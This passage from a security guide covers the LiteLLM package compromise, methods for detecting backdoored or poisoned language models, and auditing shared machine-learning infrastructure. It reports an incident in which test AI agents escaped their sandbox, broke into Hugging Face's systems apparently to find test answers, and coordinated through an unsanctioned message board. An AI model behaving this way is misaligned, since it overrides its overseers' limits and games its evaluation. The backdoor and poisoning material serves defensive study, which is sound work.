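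The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) attributes this figure to ClickPy, a service that publishes PyPI statistics. The number of victims may differ, because one build system can download a package many times and PyPI statistics exclude container images. The security firm Socket estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, which averages about 237,000 in 104 minutes. If traffic was normal that morning, only about a fifth of downloads were of the new version, probably because many systems had pinned an older one.

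The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) describes three added files that stole credentials and could download more code. Within hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys to see which AI models the keys could access. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports that no organization had publicly confirmed a breach as of 26 October, and that investigators linked the March attack to a group called TeamPCP. Ankura found no established link between that group and the October attack.

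### Which checks would have caught each release

The table applies the checks to the March packages and to version 1.107.0. LiteLLM was not yet signing releases in March, so the answers for the March packages assume that a customer could already have required signatures and provenance.

| Check | March packages caught? | October release caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Digest the company approved earlier | Yes | Yes |
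| Digest shown by the public registry that day | No | No |
| Valid signature from the project | Yes | No |
| Valid provenance, any repository | Yes | No |
| Provenance with the exact repository name | Yes | Yes, if the record lists the code the build fetched |
| Scan of the source code | No | No |
| Package contents compared with the source | Yes | Yes |
| Admission rule that requires a signature | Yes | No |
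| Admission rule that requires an approved digest | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated check against the approved list | Yes, after it started | Yes, after it started |
| Hardware attestation, expected value taken from the published release | No | No |

In March, the attackers could publish packages but could not run the project's build system, so requiring a signature or provenance record would have stopped them. In October, the attacker ran the real release process, so the signature was genuine and would have passed the verification LiteLLM recommended. It would still pass today, because discovering malware doesn't invalidate a signature. The company therefore has to block the bad digests explicitly.

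Provenance could have caught the October release only through the repository name. Even an exact-match rule might miss a case like this. LiteLLM's release workflow was in one repository and fetched the gateway's code from another. SLSA requires only a best effort to list everything a build fetches, so a valid record could include the genuine release repository and omit the lookalike. The attacker could also have avoided the mismatch by using the owner's token to change the real source code, although other engineers would have been more likely to notice.

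Comparing the package with its source would have revealed the three added files. A byte-for-byte comparison is harder, because version 1.107.0 came in seven builds for different systems, and compiling the same source twice can produce slightly different files. Listing the files that are only in the package is easier, and someone can review the unexpected ones.

An approved-digest rule would have worked in both cases because it would have kept a new release out of service until someone at the company reviewed it. The rule gives no such protection if a script automatically approves whatever the publisher releases. A container that specified "latest" could have received the malware without anyone at the company changing a file if it restarted during the 154 minutes and downloaded the image again. The repeated check would have detected this, but the malware might already have stolen the container's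 keys.

The simplest additional protection is for the company to wait seven days before approving any new release. This avoids malicious versions that the publisher finds and removes within hours. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff announced a similar waiting period for LiteLLM's own dependencies. An urgent security fix may justify an exception, but someone should then compare its contents with the source.

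The company should also test new releases on an isolated machine, with keys that work only for testing. Version 1.107.0 could steal credentials as soon as Python started, so a test job with real provider keys would have exposed them even if the release later failed the test.

### Cleaning up and changing the signing process

LiteLLM advised affected users not to begin by running pip, the usual tool for removing Python packages. Pip runs on Python, so starting it would have started the malware again. Users first had to delete the malicious files from the command line and stop the background process. LiteLLM preferred that they rebuild the environment from version 1.106.2. They also had to replace every key the machine could reach. A machine could still be compromised even if users found none of the known files.

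LiteLLM temporarily removed all but one member from its GitHub organization and began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers. It replaced its signing key on 23 October and published the new key's fingerprint on 30 October, when GitHub also showed the commit that introduced the key as verified. A new key from a recently compromised project looks much like one an attacker has planted, so a customer should confirm the fingerprint through a second channel, such as a known contact at the company.

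According to a later update in LiteLLM's *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* (2026), the project switched to keyless cosign signing on 15 November, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. This removes the stored key that an attacker could copy and use elsewhere. Keyless signing would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker ran the genuine workflow and Sigstore would have issued a certificate for it. But it would have left an entry in a public log, which the attacker could not delete, unlike the workflow records.

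Customers also have to update their policies, because a rule that requires the old key will reject the new releases. The new rule should specify LiteLLM's exact release workflow.

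## Looking for hidden behaviour in a model that passes its checks

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a fixed phrase, a writing style or a topic. If the card company approves a model that already has a backdoor, the digest will match, the signature will verify and the canary prompts will pass, because the company recorded its baseline from the same model. Drift statistics will show nothing either, since the model behaves normally on almost every request.

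A backdoor can also enter through retraining. If someone has planted examples in the production data to change what the model learns, the company will train the backdoor into its own model and then sign the result.

### Why random review misses a rare trigger

Suppose one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the assistant answers a million requests a day. The backdoor then changes ten answers a day. Even if all ten are bad, the share of good answers falls by only 0.001 percentage points, far below the noise floor. If staff read 1,000 random transcripts a day, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is

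$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1000} \approx 1\%$$

At that rate, they would need about 69 days for an even chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance in a single day, they would have to read about 259,000 transcripts. They would also have to recognize the answer as wrong, which is hard if the backdoor adds a small security flaw to otherwise normal code.

Targeted sampling improves these odds by giving every request a suspicion score and sending the highest-scoring ones to reviewers. The score might rise when a tool call goes to a new destination, when the prompt contains a rare string, or when a second model gives a very different answer. If the score flags half of the triggered requests and 0.1% of the others, staff would read about 1,005 transcripts, five of them triggered. The chance of catching at least one triggered request in a day rises from 1% to 99.9% for the same amount of reading. But a trigger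 that looks like an ordinary question and produces a plausible answer may get a low score, so part of the sample should still be chosen at random.

Live traffic cannot reveal a backdoor until a request triggers it. To find one earlier, the team has to examine the model itself. This usually requires the weights, so it is rarely possible when an outside provider hosts the model.

### Scanning for a trigger

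Researchers at Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight language models in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples from their training. The scanner uses this to narrow the search:

1. Prompt the model with only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings. The model often responds with pieces of its training data.
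2. Collect strings that recur in these outputs as candidate triggers.
3. Add each candidate to a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if one of them changes the answers substantially.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, averaged over a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

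$L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model uses the candidate $x$ when it processes the prompt's tokens, based on its attention weights. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how varied the possible outputs are, and $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to a narrow set of unusual outputs.

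Testing for these signals requires a candidate trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in BERT, an older language model, attention concentrated on trigger tokens only when the input contained the trigger, so examining attention on ordinary prompts would not reveal the backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

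The detection rate also covers a limited variety of backdoors. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and the same target sentence, and half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A backdoor planted with a much smaller share of poisoned data may leave less for the scanner to extract. For the insecure-code models, the last step used a tool that counts security flaws, so an operator looking for another kind of harm would need a test suited to it.

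The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked too, and in the smallest model a single token from it activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful answers. Models vary in how closely an input must match the trigger, and a backdoor that needs a closer match would be harder to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs and may miss other kinds. The company recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

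### Comparing a model with a reference

If the team has both a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, it can look at what the fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts one set of weights from the other and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score $s_t$ with its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ across about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base:

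$$z_t = \frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

In one example, the trigger phrase was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. A version that also adjusts for the overall size of the weight changes flagged none of six clean models.

The method never runs the suspect model, which is useful if the team doesn't trust that model. But Khilar shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. There is also no evidence that it works on models much larger than a billion parameters. Other weight-based detectors have been less accurate on larger models. Khilar cites one whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

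A comparison of activations, the values a model computes while processing an input, doesn't require the original base model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model they assume to be clean, which may come from a different family. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The method then ranks new prompts by the remaining gap, summed over the layers $l$:

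$$s(x)=\sum_l \bigl\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\bigr\|$$

The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. Most of the models had 7 billion parameters. They scored the top ten groups on a scale where 1 is the best possible ranking. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order.

Prompts that resemble the trigger can also rank high, so the team doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly, but the signal is much weaker. For a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, triggered prompts scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that only resembled the trigger scored three above. The test set also included a few groups of prompts that the researchers chose because they were close to the triggers. The researchers would expect any large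 collection to contain such groups, but a team with a narrower set of prompts might find nothing.

The method ranks prompts, so someone still has to read the top ones and decide whether the model's answers are suspicious. It may find backdoors that Microsoft's scanner misses. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorized training data in their own backdoored model, which had the trigger in about 5% of its training examples.

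### Probes on live requests

The team can also use a model's activations to score requests for targeted sampling. If it hosts the model, it can run a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of these activations, on every request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting prompts that didn't contain the trigger.

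Even a probe this accurate can produce many false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose 10 in a million requests contain the trigger, and the probe flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Reviewers would then get nine affected transcripts among about 10,000 harmless ones. It makes more sense to review the 1,000 highest scores each day than to block every flagged request.

A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, some of which people can interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used these features to separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers. They also found that switching off a feature that detects a trigger doesn't necessarily stop the behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding an unknown trigger from a known harmful action. Their methods worked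 on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

| Method | What the team needs | Detection | False alarms | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scan (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights | 36 of 41 with fixed output, 5 of 6 with insecure code | None of 13 | 270 million to 14 billion |
| Weight comparison (Khilar) | Weights, base model, about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | None of 6 | Under 400 million |
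| Activation comparison (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights, a clean public model, ordinary prompts | Ranking score of 0.30 to 0.80 | Gives a ranking only | Mostly 7 billion |
| Linear probes | Activations for each request, contrasting prompts | AUC above 0.99 on test models | Depend on the threshold | Not reported in the summary |
| Autoencoder features (*LLM Forensics*) | Activations, known triggers | Near-perfect separation | Very few in the test | 1 billion and 8 billion |

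TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, tested many detectors of hidden behaviour over several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis is fast but works best on small models. Searching for the trigger took more computing and was arguably the most successful approach, although the report considers traditional methods impractical for large language models.

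The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are trigger-like shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. If the card company finds a merchant code that makes almost any fraudulent payment look genuine, that alone doesn't prove tampering. The company should fix the weakness either way, because criminals can exploit it whether it was planted or learned from ordinary data.

### Checking data before retraining

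Poisoning a large model may take few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In their tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

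The backdoor in the main experiment made the model produce gibberish, which may be easier to teach than a more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Still, a company can't assume that a large volume of clean data will neutralise a few hundred bad examples.

Random checks of the data have the same weakness as random checks of transcripts. If 250 of a million conversations are poisoned, a review of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of including one. The company can use more specific checks before it admits new data:

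- Limit how many examples can come from one source. With a limit of five per customer, 250 poisoned conversations would require at least 50 accounts.
- Look for rare phrases that almost always occur with the same outcome. If 10% of conversations end in a refund, a phrase that appears in 40 of them should lead to about four refunds, so 38 would need an explanation.
- Compare new labels with a set that investigators have checked, especially for fraud reports that customers submit themselves.
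- Keep each month's data as a separate batch, so that the team can retrain without a suspicious one.

The phrase check won't find a trigger based on meaning or style, so the team should also scan the retrained model before release. The team is well placed to do this because it has the previous version as a reference and can train a few clean versions for comparison.

### The theoretical limit

No detector can find every backdoor if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for two situations. A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if every efficient test $A$ gives almost the same results on clean and backdoored models:

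$$\bigl|\Pr[A(M_{\text{clean}})=1]-\Pr[A(M_{\text{backdoor}})=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cryptography, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $\lambda$. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some power of $\lambda$.

In the black-box case, where the defender can only send inputs and see the outputs, the result applies to any model and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. In the white-box case, where the defender also has the weights and training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks built on random features. It assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training and that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. Khilar cites later work that extends such results to image models and other deep networks.

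These proofs concern attackers who can influence more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attack works only if the model can learn, through ordinary training, the rule that separates triggered inputs from normal ones. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

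Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. For an easy rule, the attacker's model reached 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs and the defender's reached 85% to 93%. For a hard rule, both stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

Kaneko's argument doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, and it gives little help in finding a backdoor that nobody has noticed, because the defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which are usually missing until an incident has occurred. After an incident, the team can use the affected requests to learn the wider rule that triggers the backdoor instead of blocking one phrase at a time. When choosing a supplier, it also matters that a dishonest publisher can alter the weights directly, while someone who can only add data to the company's retraining set faces the limits Kaneko describes.

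### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

A company can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Further training on trusted data sometimes helps. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, at least 1,700 more training steps on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. How much it weakened depended on the mix of poisoned data. But Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against adversarial prompts made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that more specialized training has reduced backdoors in tests where the trigger was unknown. Reese and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

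Controlling the inputs can prevent a trigger from reaching the model. The fraud model needs only a fixed set of fields, so the company can reject unknown values, round amounts and drop any field that doesn't improve predictions. The assistant has to accept free text, so its inputs are much harder to control. Removing invisible characters and unusual markup may break a trigger that depends on exact text, but a trigger based on the topic of a question would survive. Limits on the assistant's actions are more dependable. If the payments system requires a separate approval for every large refund, the assistant can't issue one by itself, even when triggered.

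## Auditing a shared environment

A separate approval for large refunds works only if nobody can change the approval rule unnoticed. The card company runs its payment tools, fraud model and assistant on one cluster of machines that other teams also use. The teams also share a model registry, a build system and a notebook server, where analysts run code in a web browser. Someone with broad rights in one of these systems may be able to change another team's artifacts.

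An audit of a shared environment covers a fixed period and checks who had access, what they did, and whether the running artifacts match the approved ones. It also checks for excessive access that nobody has misused yet, whereas monitoring looks for signs of misuse as they appear.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face published an unusual amount about its investigation, and several of the examples below come from that material.

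| Step | Continuously | Every quarter | After an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set scope and independence | | Confirm systems, dates and auditors | Add everything the affected accounts could reach |
| List identities | Alert on new accounts and keys | Confirm an owner for each | Replace every key an intruder could have read |
| Compare permissions | Alert on new administrator rights | Review granted, used and needed rights | Start with the affected accounts |
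| Collect logs | Copy them to the separate store | Check coverage and retention | Preserve them before they expire |
| Reconcile artifacts | Compare running digests with approved ones | Trace a sample back to its approvals | Check every image, package and model |
| Sample jobs | | Review a random sample and all high-risk jobs | Review every job the affected accounts ran |
| Test tenant isolation | Run automated tests daily | Try new routes by hand | Repeat the tests after the repair |
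| Record and retest | Track open findings | Retest closed findings | Retest before normal service resumes |

### Scope and independence

The scope should name the systems, the dates and anything the auditors have left out. Teams tend to forget supporting systems. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says dataset-processing pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as plumbing. The auditors should build their own list of systems from network scans and cloud bills, then compare it with the teams' list.

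The audit dates have to fit the log retention period. If the company keeps logs for 90 days and starts an audit two weeks after the quarter ends, it has already lost the logs from roughly the first two weeks of that quarter.

Cluster administrators shouldn't audit their own changes. Staff from another team can do a quarterly audit if they have read-only access, take the logs directly from the log store and choose their own samples. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, recommends bringing in outside experts for audits and penetration tests.

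### People, services and agents

The auditors need a list of every identity that can act in the environment, including people, the service accounts that programs use, and agents, in which a language model chooses the actions. For each identity, the list should give an owner, a purpose, the date of last use and the expiry date of each credential. The auditors can then compare the human accounts with the current staff list to find former employees who still have access, and the service accounts with running workloads to find accounts whose jobs have ended.

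Each agent should have its own account, because if an agent uses an employee's token, its actions appear in the audit log as that employee's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with firm limits on its access.

Notebooks need a separate check because an analyst may log in to a database from one and then go on leave, with the session still open and the credential still valid. A daily job can list notebooks that have been idle for a week but still hold a valid credential, close them and revoke the credential.

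Even a complete list of accounts can miss forged tokens. Anyone who obtains a signing key can create valid tokens without going through the login system. This happened during the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the consultancy noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. To find forged tokens, the auditors should compare the tokens that services accepted with those the login system recorded issuing.

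### Granted, used and needed permissions

Suppose the notebook server's service account has 40 permissions. According to the logs, it used six of them in the past 90 days. Its owner can justify eight, including five of the six that were used.

- The company can remove 32 permissions that the account doesn't need.
- It should keep three that the account needs but did not use, such as the right to restore a backup.
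- It should investigate the one that the account used without needing it.

A tool that removes every unused permission would remove 34 permissions, including the three the account needs, and keep the one that should be investigated.

The auditors also have to look for permissions that users can gain indirectly. In Kubernetes, a pod is a group of one or more containers that run together, and a namespace is a named section of the cluster. Someone who can create pods in a namespace can run one under any service account there and gain that account's permissions. An analyst with no direct access to the model registry may therefore be able to write to it through a pod.

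Kubernetes also has a built-in group, system:masters, whose members bypass the normal permission checks, so removing an account's roles does not limit it while it remains in the group. The cluster keeps no list of members. Membership comes from certificates or the login system, so auditors have to check those. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's technical account, reports that one shared credential was in this group and had administrator rights on several clusters. noze attributes this to a provisioning error. A permission review could have found it without any sign of an attack. Hugging Face has since given each cluster its own credentials.

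Some permissions are reasonable separately but dangerous when one account holds them together. No account should be able to both register a model version and approve it for service. An account that can change source code also shouldn't be able to turn off the review rule. In the attack on LiteLLM's release pipeline, an owner's stolen token could do both.

### Signals in the logs

| Log | Signal | Common harmless cause |
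|---|---|---|
| Cluster | A new privileged workload, or an account that suddenly reads many secrets | New monitoring software |
| Cloud | A service token used from a new network | A move to another region |
| Log store | A shorter retention period | An attempt to cut costs |
| Model registry | A write outside the release process, or a stage change without approval | An urgent repair by hand |
| Storage behind the registry | A changed weight file with no matching registry entry | A storage migration |
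| Source control | A disabled review rule or a new build workflow | A reorganized repository |
| Notebook server | An idle notebook with live credentials | An analyst on leave |

A privileged workload has nearly the same control over its machine as an administrator. A stage change moves a model version from one stage to another, such as from testing to production. Some registries use movable labels instead of stages, and auditors should check those the same way.

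The NSA and CISA warn in their *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022) that Kubernetes does not keep an audit log unless the operator configures one. A log set to the "metadata" level shows that someone created a pod but not whether the pod was privileged, since that information is in the body of the request. Requests for secrets should stay at the metadata level, because more detailed logs would contain copies of the secrets.

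Amazon's CloudTrail service records administrative actions by default but not reads and writes of individual stored files. If the registry keeps its weights in Amazon storage, someone could overwrite a weight file without leaving an entry in either log. GitHub keeps Git events, such as pushes and clones, in its audit log for only seven days, so the company has to export them continuously for a quarterly audit to cover the whole quarter.

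For each registry write, the auditors can then look for a release job that produced the same digest and for the reviewed code change behind that job. If 121 of 130 writes match and seven of the others have a ticket for an urgent repair, the remaining two need an explanation.

The security vendor Elastic mapped public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion to its own detection rules. The rules cover privileged pods, bursts of reads of stored secrets, newly issued service tokens, and cloud credentials used from new addresses. Elastic recommends keeping these alerts on even when an approved agent or data processor triggers them. It replayed the intrusion with mock data and does not claim complete coverage, so the exercise is better evidence of which signals exist than of how reliably its product would catch them.

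Each of these signals is weak alone. Suppose the environment has 500 identities, and each of four signals appears for 1% of them on a normal day. Alerting on each signal separately would produce 20 alerts a day. If the signals were independent, two or more would appear together for some identity about twice a week, and three or more about once in 500 days. In practice, one new deployment can trigger several signals, so they will coincide more often. Raising an alert's severity with each additional signal still makes sense.

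### Reconciling artifacts and sampling jobs

The repeated digest check described earlier covers services that run for weeks. A shared cluster also runs thousands of short jobs, many of which start and finish between scheduled checks. The auditors should use the cluster's logs to list everything that ran during the period and compare each image with the approved list.

Auditors should compare commands, service accounts and attached storage as well as image digests. An approved Python image can run any script a user gives it, so a matching digest provides little information about what the job did.

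Auditors don't have time to examine every job closely, so they take a random sample. For each sampled job, they check who submitted it, which code it ran, what data it read and wrote, which network addresses it contacted and which credentials it held. If 2% of jobs are irregular, the chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one is $1-0.98^{150}$, or about 95%. Reviewing that sample at 20 minutes per job takes 50 hours.

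The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize every irregular job they see. If they recognize only 80%, the chance of finding at least one falls to 91%, and they would need a sample of 186 to get back to 95%.

Such a sample is good for finding common bad habits, such as jobs with passwords in their settings, but nearly useless for finding a single hidden intrusion. If one of 50,000 jobs in a quarter belongs to an intruder, a sample of 150 has a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditors would have to review 47,500 jobs. A clean sample of 150 supports the claim that fewer than about 2% of jobs are irregular, which could still be nearly 1,000 jobs.

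The auditors should therefore review every job in high-risk groups, such as those that ran with administrator rights, wrote to the registry or contacted a new address. Suppose 600 jobs qualify. If an intruder's job has a 70% chance of being among them, the auditors have a 70% chance of examining it, compared with 1.2% if they reviewed 600 jobs chosen at random.

Repeated jobs can also distort a random sample. If one nightly pipeline accounts for 60% of jobs, about 90 of the 150 sampled jobs will be runs of that pipeline. The auditors can group jobs with identical code and settings, and sample the groups instead. They should draw the sample after the period ends, so nobody knows in advance which jobs will be reviewed.

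### Testing tenant isolation

A tenant is a team, customer or agent that shares the environment but should not have access to the others' data. In Kubernetes, tenants usually get separate namespaces, which separate names and permissions but not network traffic. According to the NSA and CISA's guide, pods can by default connect to each other freely, including across namespaces. The operator has to add network policies to restrict these connections, and a policy has no effect if the cluster's network software does not support it, so an auditor cannot confirm that tenants are isolated by reading the settings alone.

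The auditors can create two test tenants, A and B, with harmless marked data, and try to get from one to the other.

| Shared part | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connect from A to a service in B | Blocked |
| Storage and registry | Read B's test file from A, then try to overwrite it | Both refused |
| Secrets | Request B's test credential from A | Refused |
| Cloud metadata service | Request the machine's own cloud credentials from A | Blocked |
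| Caches, queues and package proxies | Leave a marked value from A and look for it from B | B can't find it |
| Local disk and GPU memory | Run a job for A, then one for B on the same machine | No trace of A's data |
| Retrieval index | Ask A's assistant about a fact that is only in B's documents | The answer does not contain it |

The cloud metadata service is an internal address where a machine can get temporary credentials for its cloud account. ZenML reports that, after the intrusion, Hugging Face blocked all of its pods from reaching this service.

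For each test, the auditors should confirm that B can still use its own data. Otherwise a refusal might only mean that the service is down. They should also check that the refused request appears in the logs and that the right alert fires.

Auditors need to check whether one tenant can leave information in a shared service for another to read, as well as whether tenants can connect directly, because indirect routes are easy to overlook. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, a security engineer's analysis of OpenAI's report, points out that OpenAI had isolated its test agents from each other but let all of them reach one shared component with network access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate the attack. A test for direct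 connections between two such agents would have found none.

### Findings and retests

A finding should record what the auditors observed, the evidence, the systems affected, an owner and a deadline. "The notebook service account could overwrite production models on 3 November", with the test's log entry attached, is easier to act on than "Notebook permissions are too broad".

Someone other than the person who made the repair should repeat the original test. The auditors should also search for the same problem elsewhere, because a setting copied from a template may exist on every cluster. If a closed finding returns, a deployment script has probably recreated the old setting, and the team has to change the script. If a manager accepts a risk instead of removing it, the record should include the manager's name and a date for reviewing the decision.

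### Exposed machine learning platforms

Much shared machine learning software was built for trusted networks and becomes dangerous when strangers can reach it. Ray, for example, is an open-source system that spreads Python jobs across many machines. Its job interface required no login, so anyone who could connect to it could run commands. The security firm Oligo reported in *ShadowRay* (2024) that attackers had exploited this for about seven months and compromised hundreds of clusters. Some held database passwords, cloud keys and tokens for AI services.

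Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability because it had told operators to run Ray only in a controlled network. Oligo noted that some scanners leave out disputed vulnerabilities, so a company could get a clean scan while its cluster was open to anyone. In *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), Oligo described a new campaign and counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet. Ray added a token login late that year, at first as an option, so auditors have to check that each cluster uses it.

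MLflow, which many teams use as a model registry, also had no login by default when the security company Protect AI published *Hacking AI* (2023). *Hacking AI* described a flaw that let anyone who could reach an MLflow server read files on it, including any cloud keys stored there. Upgrading MLflow fixed the flaw, but visitors could still change the model records on a server without a login.

Kubeflow runs machine learning workflows on Kubernetes. Its dashboard was reachable only from inside the cluster by default, but some operators exposed it to the internet for convenience. Microsoft's Yossi Weizman reported in *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) that attackers had used such dashboards to run cryptocurrency miners on tens of clusters. His *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (2021) describes a second campaign, in which the attackers ran their miners in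 official TensorFlow images. The jobs' commands, their network connections or a sudden rise in GPU use could have revealed the mining, but a check of the images would have found nothing wrong.

Notebook servers are similarly risky because they are designed to run code. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities includes CVE-2026-39987, a flaw in the marimo notebook that version 0.23.0 fixes. In one attack that used this flaw, the intruder made 12 different cloud API calls from 11 network addresses. A rule that counts calls per address could easily miss this, so counting them per credential is better.

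The NSA and CISA's Kubernetes guide recommends separating networks, using firewalls and strong authentication, giving each workload as few privileges as possible, and reviewing the settings periodically. Auditors can check the result by trying to open every dashboard and API without credentials. They should do this from the internet, from an ordinary employee's laptop and from another tenant's job. CISA's catalogue is useful for deciding what to patch first, but it won't reveal a server that someone left open by choice or by mistake.

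### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection of the intrusion to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system correlated several signals to flag the intrusion, which no single alert had revealed. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the breach before hearing from OpenAI.

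The response still began late. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, describes the delay. According to ZenML's summary, the security system linked the signals but misjudged their severity, so it did not alert the engineer on call. SANS, a security training organization, likewise says that alerts arrived over a weekend with the wrong severity and that nobody was paged. noze reads the timeline differently and says that correlation was missing. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that correlation exposed the attack, which supports ZenML's account.

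By noze's count, the attacker carried out about two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions over one weekend, with 7,677 on Saturday 11 July and 3,892 on Sunday. These figures cover the whole campaign, including actions outside Hugging Face's systems that the company could not have seen at the time.

Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The system had originally rated a serious alert as minor, which faster paging wouldn't fix, so ZenML reports that Hugging Face also assigned critical severity to certain patterns of behaviour and flagged tokens that appear in unexpected places. A company can test both the severity ratings and the paging by harmlessly imitating an attack early on a Sunday morning and measuring how long a person takes to respond.

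### Reconstructing what happened

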